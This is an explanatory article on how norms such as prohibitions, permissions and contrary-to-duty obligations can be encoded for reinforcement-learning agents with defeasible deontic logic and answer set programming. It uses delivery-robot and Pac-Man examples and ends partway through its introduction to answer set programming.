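# Encoding norms for reinforcement-learning agents with defeasible deontic logic and answer set programming

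## What is a norm, and why is it hard to give one to a learning agent?

A norm is a standard for acceptable behaviour, such as a traffic law, a moral rule or a point of etiquette. People state norms with words like "must", "may" and "unless", but a reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns only from numbers. The agent is a computer program trained by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. A small research field tries to make norms usable by RL agents with the help of deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation and permission.

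Two formal languages recur in this work. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) is a rule-based logic in which exceptions and stronger rules can overturn a conclusion. In answer set programming (ASP), a problem is stated as logical rules and a solver computes its solutions. With either language, a person writes the agent's norms explicitly as a norm base, and a reasoner works out what the norms require in the agent's current situation. Nearly all the experiments use small simulated worlds, especially versions of the arcade game Pac-Man.

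The aim is compliance with norms, which is more modest than morality. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) treats ethical, legal and social norms alike and avoids claiming to build an ethical agent. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives a reason for that caution. Researchers who stipulate that a set of norms is moral have a clear test of "moral" behaviour, but it is far from obvious that morality consists in obeying such a set.

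### How an RL agent learns

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

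For a delivery robot on a city street, a state might record the robot's position and speed and whether a parked lorry blocks the road ahead. The actions might be to drive on, turn, speed up, slow down or wait. The robot could lose one point at each step, to discourage delay, and gain a hundred for completing a delivery.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

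G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives three steps later adds 72.9 to the return. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Many agents find such a policy using Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Once the Q-values are right, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

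Q-learning, a widely used method, starts from arbitrary values and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent's current estimate is 4, the reward is −1, the best Q-value in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The reward plus the discounted future value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the estimate moves halfway from 4 to 8, to 6. During training the agent usually takes some actions at random, so that it also tries moves that look poor at first.

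Norms refer to things like cycle lanes and blocked roads, but a state may be just a row of coordinates. A labelled Markov decision process connects the two with a labelling function L, which maps each state to the set of facts true in it, such as {lane, slow}. The programmer can supply L exactly in a simulated world, but Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that an exact L is a strong assumption for many real problems.

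### Kinds of norm

A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under a condition. O(A | B) means that A is obligatory when B is true. A prohibition F(A | B) is the obligation O(¬A | B), where ¬ means "not". An agent violates O(A | B) when B is true and A is false.

A permission allows an action without requiring it, so an agent cannot violate one. An action is weakly permitted if nothing prohibits it, as whistling in the street is when no rule forbids it. An action is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it, typically as an exception to a prohibition that would otherwise apply. The difference matters to a programmer because adding a prohibition removes a weak permission, while a strong permission is meant to remain in force.

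Constitutive norms have the form "A counts as B in context C". They connect the concrete facts an agent can register with the abstract terms in which people write laws. Neufeld gives the example of a hospital system under the rule "violating patient privacy is prohibited". Opening file X conflicts with that rule only if the norm base contains a further norm that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. Including this norm also makes clear why the file is off limits.

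Some duties extend over time. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true until a deadline, such as staying below a speed limit until the end of a school zone. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring something about at least once before a deadline, such as returning a library book by Friday. Neufeld's dissertation uses "maintenance obligation" more loosely, for any duty that binds whenever its condition holds. To detect a missed deadline, a program needs a record that the duty arose, and an ordinary Markov state may not include one.

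A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent violates another obligation. Neufeld distinguishes two kinds. In a compensatory case, fulfilling the secondary duty makes up for the violation, as when a contract allows late delivery for a fee. In a sub-ideal case, the secondary duty only keeps matters from getting worse, and the violation still stands. An agent that confused the two might treat a serious prohibition as one it may violate as long as it fulfills the secondary duty.

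Norms can also conflict. A rule against speeding conflicts directly with a duty to rush a dying child to hospital, since one forbids what the other requires. A duty to be at work and a duty to be at one's mother's birthday party conflict only because nobody can be in two places at once. Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for a situation in which every available action violates some norm. The agent must still do something, so it needs a way to choose the least bad action.

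### The puzzles of Chisholm and Forrester

The obvious tool for reasoning about all this would be standard deontic logic, the system that students usually meet first. It adds to ordinary logic an operator O, "it ought to be that", and three principles:

- K: if it ought to be that p implies q, then if p ought to be, q ought to be. In symbols, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- D: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In symbols, Op → ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* give this axiom the name "No Conflicts".
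- Necessitation: every logical truth ought to be.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described an everyday situation that this logic cannot represent. In the version that *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) uses, it concerns a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
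4. Jones does not go.

The four sentences are plainly compatible, and none of them follows from the others. Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) gives the standard translation, which is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. A contradiction then takes four steps:

1. From O(g → t), principle K yields Og → Ot.
2. Since Og holds, Ot follows: Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming.
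3. Since ¬g and ¬g → O¬t hold, O¬t follows: Jones ought not to tell them.
4. By principle D, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts the O¬t of the previous step.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. A program that reasoned this way about Jones would conclude that every action is both obligatory and forbidden, so it could give an agent no guidance just when something had gone wrong.

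Translating the conditionals differently removes the contradiction, but the sentences are then no longer independent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists independence among the conditions an adequate translation should meet. One could write "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" as g → Ot, but this follows from the fact that Jones does not go (¬g), because a conditional with a false first half is true. One could instead write "if Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them" as O(¬g → ¬t), but this follows from Og, because g logically implies (¬g → ¬t).

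The problem arises because the two duties assume different situations. Jones's duty to announce his visit applies in the ideal case, where he goes, while his duty to keep silent applies in the actual case, where he stays at home. Standard deontic logic uses a single operator for both duties and cannot withdraw a conclusion when the facts depart from the ideal.

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle, also known as the gentle murder paradox, is shorter. Smith ought not to kill Jones. If Smith does kill him, Smith ought to kill him gently. Smith kills him. The sensible conclusion is that, given the circumstances, the killing ought to be gentle. But killing gently implies killing, and in standard deontic logic, as *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains, whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory. Smith therefore ought to kill Jones, which contradicts the prohibition. *A logic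 for default deontic reasoning* (2025) still uses both puzzles to check that a secondary duty takes effect while the primary one stands.

Standard deontic logic also fails to handle strong permission. If p is obligatory but an exception makes it not obligatory, the logic contains both Op and ¬Op, which is a contradiction. Many richer logics avoid these results, but Neufeld objects that they tend to require a lot of computation and that few have a usable theorem prover.

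### Three norms for a delivery robot

The same difficulties arise in a very ordinary set of traffic rules. Suppose the delivery robot has to obey three norms:

- Keep out of the cycle lane.
- You may enter the cycle lane if the road is blocked.
- If you are in the cycle lane, go slowly.

In the notation above, these are F(lane), a strong permission for lane under the condition blocked, and O(slow | lane). The speed rule is an ordinary conditional duty when a lorry blocks the road, because the robot is then permitted to be in the lane. When the road is clear, the robot should not be there, so the rule acts as a contrary-to-duty obligation. If the programmer carelessly writes that a robot in the lane "ought to drive slowly in the lane", it follows in standard deontic logic that the robot ought to be in the lane, which is Forrester's problem.

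An RL engineer might skip the logic and subtract points whenever the robot enters the lane. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), punishing non-compliant state-action pairs is the typical approach in the field. Suppose, for example, that the relevant stretch of street is ten cells long. The robot covers two cells per step at normal speed and one when it goes slowly. It loses one point per step and a further p points for each step in the lane, with no discounting. When a lorry blocks the road, the robot can also take a detour of 28 steps.

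| Route when the road is blocked | Steps | Cost | Cost if p = 5 | Cost if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Cycle lane at normal speed | 5 | 5(1 + p) | 30 | 7.5 |
| Cycle lane, slowly | 10 | 10(1 + p) | 60 | 15 |

With a penalty of 5, the robot takes the detour. It breaks no norm, but the permission to use the lane has no effect on its behaviour. With a penalty of 0.5, it uses the lane at normal speed and so breaks the speed rule. The low penalty also fails when the road is open but heavy traffic stretches the trip along it to eight steps. The robot then loses fewer points by taking the lane (7.5), so it enters unlawfully. No choice of p makes the robot go slowly in the lane, because the slow trip always loses exactly twice as many points as the fast one. The penalty was meant to protect cyclists, but it gives the robot another reason to go fast.

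A better reward function penalizes being in the lane only while the road is clear, and separately penalizes speed in the lane. Any speed penalty above one point per step then gives the slow trip the lower total penalty. So rewards can express these three norms. But to find the right penalties, the engineer first had to work out by hand how the prohibition, the exception and the speed rule interact, which is the reasoning the agent was supposed to be spared.

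Doing this by hand becomes harder as the norm base grows. Neufeld's example is the law on red lights where right turns are allowed. Proceeding at a red light is forbidden, but turning right is permitted if it is safe. Turning right also counts as proceeding. Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe, and so may many other things. Whether an action in a given state deserves a penalty depends on all of these rules together, and a large state space has too many cases to list one by one. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) add in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that when norms are part of the training, any change to them requires retraining the policy from scratch.

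The reward approach treats moral good and evil as simply further goals for the user to specify. Knoks and Slavkovik call this idea sensible, but they object that when an agent is trained on human feedback, the only justification for its decisions is that they maximised the reward. A Q-value combines the time cost, the delivery bonus and the penalties into one number, so nobody can tell from it which norm was in force.

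### The Pac-Man testbed

Most of the experiments replace the street with a maze from the game Pac-Man, whose standard version here comes from teaching material at the University of California, Berkeley. Pac-Man, the agent, moves through a grid of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Each pellet earns 10 points, eating the last one wins the game and earns another 500, and every step subtracts 1. If Pac-Man collides with a ghost, the game ends and he loses 500 points. The maze also holds two power pellets. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and he can eat them for 200 points each. Since Pac-Man can eat each ghost twice and needs at least about 100 steps to clear the maze, the highest possible score is about 970 + 500 + 800 − 100 = 2,170. If he eats no ghosts, the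 highest possible score is about 1,370.

The idea of forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), which later work cites in its 2019 version. Its agent had to infer the rule from 100 demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that reconstructs a reward function from observed behaviour. The demonstrations came from a synthetic player that had learned the game with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and that made a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error.

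The inferred reward function treated eating a ghost as strongly undesirable. Over 100 games, an agent trained on it ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,268.52 points, compared with 1,675.86 for an agent that pursued only the score. A third component learned when to switch between the norm-abiding policy and the score-seeking one, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the importance of the norm. With λ at 0.215 or below, the agent ate many ghosts; above 0.22, it ate almost none. A designer can't tell from the value of λ alone which side of the threshold it falls on. The experiment also shows that a large penalty can effectively enforce a single prohibition that has no exceptions, since the synthetic player had learned not to eat ghosts from such a penalty.

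Later authors called this prohibition "vegan" and built harder norm bases around it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which must not eat the blue ghost but may eat the orange one. Neufeld describes two ways to write this norm. The first deletes the constitutive norm that eating the orange ghost counts as eating a ghost. The second keeps the general prohibition and adds a strong permission to eat the orange ghost. Both should produce the same behaviour, but only the second tests whether a system can handle exceptions. The maze also produces deadlocks, for instance when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two scared ghosts.

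The experiments do not all use the same maze. Neufeld also uses a small one of 5 by 3 cells, with 11 pellets and one ghost, where the maximum score is 799 points, or 599 without eating the ghost. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use a maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 pellets and a maximum score of 1,795. Scores from different mazes are therefore not comparable, but the number of forbidden ghosts eaten per game allows a rough comparison.

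### Who works on it

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed the literature up to the start of 2024 and found that few research teams used the same test settings. Most of the papers reviewed changed either the reward function or the policy, and many compared their agent only with one that had no ethical component.

Much of the work with explicit norms comes from TU Wien in Vienna. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni developed the DDL approach there with Governatori, who was then at the Australian research agency CSIRO. Eiter and Adam used ASP to repair policies an agent has already learned. Elsewhere, Kasenberg and Scheutz have used temporal logic, a logic of "always" and "eventually", to handle conflicting norms, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have treated ethical behaviour as a second objective alongside the agent's task.

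The Viennese groups work together in TAIGER, a project that runs from 1 May 2023 to 30 April 2027 with €799,570 from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF). WWTF's project description, *Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules*, names Bartocci (cyber-physical systems), Ciabattoni (logic) and Eiter (knowledge representation) as partners. They want to combine symbolic reasoning with RL so that an agent can handle contradictory norms, and situations where no action complies, while staying close to the best behaviour it has learned.

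## How does defeasible deontic logic decide what is obligatory?

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) derives obligations from facts and rules. An applicable rule supports its conclusion, which stands unless another applicable rule supports the opposite and no stronger rule overrides that opposing rule. New facts can therefore cancel an obligation.

### Facts, rules and priorities

The input to a DDL reasoner is a defeasible theory. Neufeld and colleagues write it as ⟨F, RO, RC, >⟩:

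- F is the set of facts. Each fact is a literal, which is a simple statement such as lane ("the robot is in the cycle lane") or its negation, ¬lane.
- RO is the set of regulative rules, whose conclusions are obligations.
- RC is the set of constitutive rules, whose conclusions are further facts.
- The superiority relation > ranks rules with opposite conclusions. If r > s, rule r prevails over rule s when both apply.

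Every rule has a name, a set of conditions (possibly empty), an arrow and a conclusion. The arrow shows which of three kinds of rule it is. *Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with cats. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions, as in "every cat is a mammal". A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence against it, as in "cats typically eat birds". A defeater (⇝) only blocks other rules. For example, "if a cat has just fed, it might not eat birds" blocks the conclusion that a cat that has just fed eats birds, but it does not establish that the cat does not eat them.

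A letter after the arrow marks the kind of conclusion. If a holds, the rule a ⇒C b makes b a fact, and the rule a ⇒O b makes b obligatory. An obligation can also be a condition. For instance, the rule O(¬lane) ⇒O ¬steerLeft means that a ban on being in the lane leads to a ban on steering left into it. Neufeld and colleagues use rules like this to derive bans on particular moves from a ban on eating ghosts.

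The norms from the previous section translate directly into rules. A duty to do p when q holds becomes q ⇒O p, and a prohibition on p when q holds becomes q ⇒O ¬p. A constitutive norm that x counts as y becomes x →C y.

Permissions are less straightforward. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign permits them. Suppose a programmer writes the ban as atLight ⇒O ¬uTurn and the exception as atLight, sign ⇒O uTurn. If the exception is the stronger rule, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. If neither rule is stronger, the ban lapses, but only because the two rules cancel out. The defeater atLight, sign ⇝O uTurn lifts the ban without obliging anyone to turn.

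Governatori and colleagues also consider a permissive rule, written with the arrow ⇒P, from which the reasoner derives an explicit permission, P(uTurn). The two devices block prohibitions in much the same way. Either can also be useful before any prohibition exists, because a ban added later does not override an explicit permission already in the norm base unless the ban ranks higher.

### Proving an obligation

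A proof in DDL has the structure of an argument in three phases. To prove that q is obligatory, the reasoner has to:

1. find a strict or defeasible regulative rule for q whose conditions all hold;
2. list every regulative rule for ¬q, including defeaters;
3. show, for each rule on the list, either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger applicable rule supports q.

Write RO[q] for the set of regulative rules with the conclusion q. A rule is "applicable" if all its conditions hold and "discarded" if at least one fails. Then q is obligatory if

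- some r in RO[q] is applicable and is not a defeater, and
- every s in RO[¬q] is discarded, or there is an applicable t in RO[q] with t > s.

If s is a defeater, t must be a strict or defeasible rule. A defeater for q would only permit q, and permissions for opposite things do not conflict. For example, a guest can be permitted to smoke and also permitted not to.

Sometimes two opposed rules apply and neither is stronger. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If the rules aren't ranked, each blocks the other in an emergency, so the reasoner derives neither a duty to enter nor a duty to stay out. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted. Logicians call this policy sceptical because the reasoner draws no conclusion when the rules don't resolve a conflict.

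DDL never makes the same thing both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the facts and strict rules are consistent and the superiority relation contains no cycle. Governatori and colleagues prove this for a version without strict rules. If q and ¬q were both obligatory, every applicable rule for q would be weaker than some applicable rule for ¬q, which would in turn be weaker than another rule for q, and so on without end. Because the set of rules is finite, this sequence would have to repeat a rule, so the superiority relation would contain a cycle.

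The output is a list of literals with tags. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* distinguishes four:

| Tag | Status of the literal |
|---|---|
| +Δ | It is a fact, or it follows from the facts by strict rules alone. |
| −Δ | It has no such proof. |
| +∂ | An applicable rule supports it, and no fact or opposing rule defeats it. |
| −∂ | Its opposite is provable, or an exhaustive search for a proof has failed. |

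The letter C after the tag marks a factual conclusion, and the letter O marks a deontic one. For example, +∂O ¬lane means that the theory forbids being in the lane. The expression −∂O ¬lane means that the reasoner searched for such a prohibition and found none that holds, so being in the lane is weakly permitted.

A literal can end up with neither +∂ nor −∂, as happens with the circular rule O(p) ⇒O p ("if p is obligatory, then p is obligatory"). The reasoner can prove O(p) only if it has already proved it, and the same holds for refuting it. A programmer who writes rules with obligations among their conditions has to watch for such loops.

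### The delivery robot's norms in DDL

The delivery robot must keep out of the cycle lane, but it may enter if the road is blocked, and it must go slowly while in the lane. DDL expresses these norms as three regulative rules. A constitutive rule adds that a parked lorry counts as blocking the road.

```
c1:  lorry   →C  blocked
r1:          ⇒O  ¬lane
r2:  blocked ⇝O  lane
r3:  lane    ⇒O  slow
r2 > r1
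```

When the robot is on the road and there is no lorry, F is empty. To test whether the robot must keep out of the lane, the reasoner first finds r1, which has no conditions and so always applies. The only opposing rule, r2, needs blocked, which only c1 can derive. Rule c1 needs lorry, which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. The reasoner therefore refutes lorry, then blocked, and discards r2. Nothing now opposes r1, so the result is +∂O ¬lane. Rule r3 needs lane, which is not a fact, so the robot has no duty to go slowly.

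When the road is blocked, F = {lorry}. Rule c1 is strict, so blocked is definitely provable and r2 applies. The prohibition r1 still applies, but it does not outrank r2, so the proof of O(¬lane) fails in its third phase and the result is −∂O ¬lane. The robot may therefore enter the lane or take the detour. It has no obligation to enter the lane, because r2 is a defeater and defeaters cannot prove obligations. If the robot does enter the lane, it breaks no norm, but F becomes {lorry, lane}, so r3 applies and the robot must go slowly.

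The ranking r2 > r1 matters if the programmer wants to derive an explicit permission, P(lane), to use as a condition in other rules. Governatori and colleagues allow this derivation only if the permissive rule beats every applicable prohibition. Lifting the ban doesn't require the ranking, because an unranked defeater also blocks a rule.

If the road is clear but the robot is in the lane, then F = {lane}. As in the earlier clear-road case, r2 fails and the reasoner proves O(¬lane). Since lane is a fact, r3 applies, and no rule supports ¬slow, so the reasoner also proves O(slow).

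| Facts | Must it keep out of the lane? | Must it go slowly? | Has it violated r1's prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | no |
| lorry | no | no | no |
| lorry, lane | no | yes | no |
| lane | yes | yes | yes |

The speed rule is an ordinary duty in the third row and a contrary-to-duty obligation in the fourth, but the programmer wrote it only once and did not have to label it as either.

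### Giving way to an ambulance

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the robot on a narrow street, and the robot can let it pass only by pulling into the cycle lane. The programmer adds:

```
r4:  ambulance ⇒O lane
```

If the road is otherwise clear, F = {ambulance}. Rule r1 supports ¬lane, r4 supports lane, and neither outranks the other. As in the park example, the reasoner proves no duty either way, so the robot may stay where it is and hold up the ambulance. The programmer can prevent this by adding r4 > r1. The reasoner can then prove O(lane) because r4 applies and outranks r1, its only opponent. Once the robot is in the lane, r3 obliges it to go slowly.

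When F = {lorry, ambulance}, the robot must pull over even if the programmer forgot to rank r4 and the ranking contains only r2 > r1. Rule r4 supports O(lane) and r1 opposes it. Although r4 does not outrank r1, the permission r2 also supports lane and does outrank r1, which is enough to defeat it. Logicians call this team defeat, because the rules for a conclusion can work together to defeat the rules against it. The outcome makes sense here, since the permission removes the only objection to giving way. But team defeat also means that a programmer cannot predict the effect of a ranking by looking at two rules alone.

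In DDL, an obligation to enter the lane guarantees only a weak permission to enter it, not an explicit one. A rule with P(lane) among its conditions therefore will not fire merely because the ambulance makes entering the lane obligatory. Governatori and colleagues offer a modified applicability condition for programmers who want weak permissions to trigger rules too.

The ranking is an input to DDL, which derives the consequences of r4 > r1 but does not justify ranking ambulances above cyclists. The ranking also has no degrees, so a programmer who wants the ambulance to have priority only up to a certain amount of danger has to describe the dangerous cases in further rules.

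### Violations without contradiction

In the last row of the table, the reasoner concludes that the robot is in the lane, that it ought not to be, and that it ought to go slowly. These conclusions are compatible because an obligation in DDL does not imply that anyone fulfils it. O(¬lane) conflicts with O(lane) and with P(lane), but not with the fact lane, which violates the obligation.

Defeasible deontic logic also handles Chisholm's puzzle without contradiction. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells his neighbours", the norms are ⇒O g, g ⇒O t and ¬g ⇒O ¬t, and ¬g is a fact. The reasoner derives O(g) from the first rule and O(¬t) from the third. It discards the second because that rule requires Jones actually to go, and his duty to go is not enough. Standard deontic logic derives O(t) from O(g), which contradicts O(¬t). A programmer who wants that inference can replace the second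 rule with O(g) ⇒O t. This rule conflicts with ¬g ⇒O ¬t, so the superiority relation must determine which prevails.

Forrester's gentle murder also causes no trouble, but for a cruder reason. The norms are ⇒O ¬kill and kill ⇒O gentle. The reasoner treats gentle as an unanalysed label, so it never infers that whoever kills gently kills. If that connection matters, the programmer has to add it as another rule.

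Someone who breaks a promise ought to have kept it and ought to apologise for breaking it. Each duty is reasonable, but together they describe a person who keeps a promise and apologises for breaking it. This problem is called pragmatic oddity, and *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, by Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, extends DDL to deal with it. The basic logic tags single literals, so it does not combine the two duties itself, but a program that reads its output as a list of things to do could still combine them.

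### Chains of compensation

Some secondary duties make up for a violation. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced an operator for them, written ⊗. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory, and that if a does not happen, b becomes obligatory and compensates for it. Chains can be longer. An invoice might carry the rule

invoice ⇒O payIn7Days ⊗ pay5%Interest ⊗ pay10%Interest.

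The operator resembles "or" with an order of preference. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal with respect to a norm if nobody has violated it, sub-ideal if someone has violated the primary duty but fulfilled a later one in the chain, and non-ideal if someone has violated every duty in the chain. Their "sub-ideal" situations are compensated ones, whereas Neufeld uses the term for situations where the violation remains.

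Modelling the contract as separate rules would give a different verdict. Suppose a customer misses the seven-day deadline, does not pay the 5 per cent, and finally pays with 10 per cent interest. Under three separate rules, the customer has broken two of them, whereas under a single chain the customer has complied, though less well than by paying on time. Governatori and colleagues consider the second verdict legally correct. They also model the Australian ban on unlicensed credit business as a chain, with a prohibition followed by a civil penalty of 2,000 units, and treat holding a licence as an explicit exception.

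To prove that a later duty in a chain is in force, the reasoner must first prove that each earlier one was in force and went unfulfilled. The 2012 definition counts a duty as unfulfilled if the facts do not include its fulfilment, even if they do not include the negation either. An invoice that arrived this morning would already count as overdue. The logic does not track time, so a program that uses chains has to supply facts about deadlines, for instance by asserting the invoice condition only after the seven days are over.

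Governatori and Rotolo's system builds chains automatically. From "a is obligatory" and "if not a, then b is obligatory", it derives a ⊗ b, because they treat a duty and its contrary-to-duty norm as a single norm. This works for contracts but not for the robot. The prohibition on entering the lane and the speed rule have this form, so the system would merge them into ¬lane ⊗ slow. A robot that strayed into the lane and drove slowly would then have compensated for its violation, although slow driving only limits the danger to cyclists. The 2012 version does not specify whether the programmer writes the chains or the system derives them. For the robot, the safer choice is to write a chain only where the law accepts fulfilling the secondary duty as compensation, and to keep the rules separate elsewhere.

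Governatori and colleagues add a similar operator, ⊙, which lists permissions in order of preference. Nobody can violate a permission, so the reasoner moves to the next one when an obligation overrides the one before it. Their example combines both operators in the case of someone who has called neither an ambulance nor the fire brigade. The first failure triggers a duty to help the injured, and the second would trigger a duty to put out the fire. A permissive rule excuses the person from helping or, failing that, from fighting the fire. The duty to help outranks this rule, so the reasoner moves to the second excuse, which outranks the duty to fight the fire. The person must therefore help but need not fight the fire.

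The ⊗ operator may be less unusual than it looks. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial fragment of its logic translates into classical modal logic, the family that includes standard deontic logic.

### Speed and software

An RL agent acts many times a minute, so a reasoner that advises it has to be fast. Governatori and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute all the conclusions of a theory in time at most proportional to its size, which they define as the number of rules plus the number of literal occurrences. The robot's five rules contain nine literal occurrences and its one fact adds another, so the theory has a size of 15.

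The algorithm simplifies the theory until nothing more changes. When it proves a literal, it deletes the literal from the conditions of every rule. When it refutes one, it deletes the rules that depend on it. A rule with no conditions left is applicable, and the algorithm then checks whether stronger rules defeat every rule that conflicts with it. Since the algorithm can delete each occurrence of a literal only once, the total work grows at most linearly with the size of the theory.

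The Pac-Man experiments use the prover SPINdle, which Lam and Governatori presented in 2009. CSIRO distributes it as free software, written in Java, that can run alone or inside another program. Along with its conclusions, SPINdle records which rules applied and which were defeated. Neufeld and colleagues use this log to find the least bad action when every action breaks some norm.

Houdini is a newer Java reasoner. Cristani and colleagues compared its first version with SPINdle on 500 randomly generated theories of 1,000 to 10,000 rules, with 8 to 40 conditions per rule. Both programs took roughly a second or less in total on average, and the reasoning took about a tenth of a second at most. These theories contained no obligations, but the norm bases for Pac-Man are far smaller, so the comparison suggests that reasoning will rarely be the bottleneck.

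The deontic version, Houdini-2.0, followed a year later. *The architecture of a reasoning system for Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an online platform that computes obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues (2023) aimed to extract a proof of each conclusion from Houdini's results. Such a proof could explain to a user why an action was forbidden. DDL also has an implementation in answer set programming.

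### What the language leaves out

Linear time is possible partly because basic DDL is propositional, meaning that its literals are indivisible labels and it has no variables that range over objects or numbers. Programmers may write a rule with variables, but only as shorthand for all its concrete instances, and the size of the theory grows with them. Pac-Man's maze needs a separate literal for each character in each cell, and a rule about ghosts within reach becomes one instance for every relevant pair of positions. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate only the instances for Pac-Man's current position at every step than to give SPINdle all of them at once.

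The basic logic also cannot do arithmetic. To apply a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, it needs another program to compare the robot's speed with the limit and add a fact such as tooFast if the speed is too high. Pasetto and colleagues report that Houdini could handle numeric constraints by 2023, but the Pac-Man experiments used SPINdle and literals.

DDL also cannot express probabilities, such as a one-in-four chance that a move breaks a norm, because a condition either holds or fails. Since the ghosts move at random, Neufeld and colleagues treat any move that could reasonably lead to Pac-Man eating a ghost as eating one. This cautious reading rules out some moves that would have turned out to be harmless.

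A defeasible theory describes a single moment, so Neufeld and colleagues limit the agent's plans to one action at a time. A reasoner working this way would allow the robot to make a turn into a side street that complies with every norm now, even if three moves later the only way out is through the cycle lane.

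## How does answer set programming represent the same norms?

Answer set programming (ASP) can weigh one serious duty against several minor ones and search many possible plans for the best, neither of which DDL can do. Gelfond and Lifschitz defined ASP's underlying semantics in 1988, and engineers now use it for tasks such as train scheduling and spacecraft diagnosis.

### Rules and answer sets

An ASP program is a list of rules of the form `head :- body.` The head holds if every condition in the body holds, and a rule without a body is a fact. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, give the example of a lamp:

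```
light_on :- power_on, not broken.
```

The word `not` expresses default negation. `not broken` holds as long as nothing in the program supports `broken`. If someone adds the fact `broken`, it no longer follows that the light is on, so default negation is a natural way to write exceptions.

ASP also has strong negation, written with a minus sign, which requires evidence that a statement is false. Suppose a robot may enter the cycle lane if there is no cyclist. The condition `not cyclist` lets a robot with a broken camera enter because it has no evidence of a cyclist, whereas `-cyclist` requires the robot to establish first that there is no cyclist.

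A solution of a program is called an answer set. It is a set of statements that obeys every rule and contains nothing without support. Consider three rules about where a robot drives:

```
road :- not lane.
lane :- not road.
slow :- lane.
```

To test whether a set S is an answer set, one proceeds as follows:

1. Delete every rule with a condition `not p` where p is in S.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
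3. Check that S obeys the rules that are left, and that no smaller subset of S also obeys them.

| Candidate S | Rules left after steps 1 and 2 | Smallest set that obeys them | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {road} | `road.` `slow :- lane.` | {road} | yes |
| {lane, slow} | `lane.` `slow :- lane.` | {lane, slow} | yes |
| {lane} | `lane.` `slow :- lane.` | {lane, slow} | no |
| {road, lane, slow} | `slow :- lane.` | the empty set | no |
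| the empty set | `road.` `lane.` `slow :- lane.` | {road, lane, slow} | no |

The other three subsets also fail, so the program has two answer sets, one for each place the robot could drive. An unresolved conflict yields no conclusion in DDL, whereas ASP lists the alternatives.

Disjunctions and choice rules are shorter ways to create alternatives. The disjunction `road | lane.` requires at least one of the two, and the choice rule `{broken} :- hit.` means that a bulb may or may not break when someone hits it. A constraint, which is a rule without a head, removes alternatives. For example, `:- broken, protected.` discards every answer set in which a protected bulb breaks.

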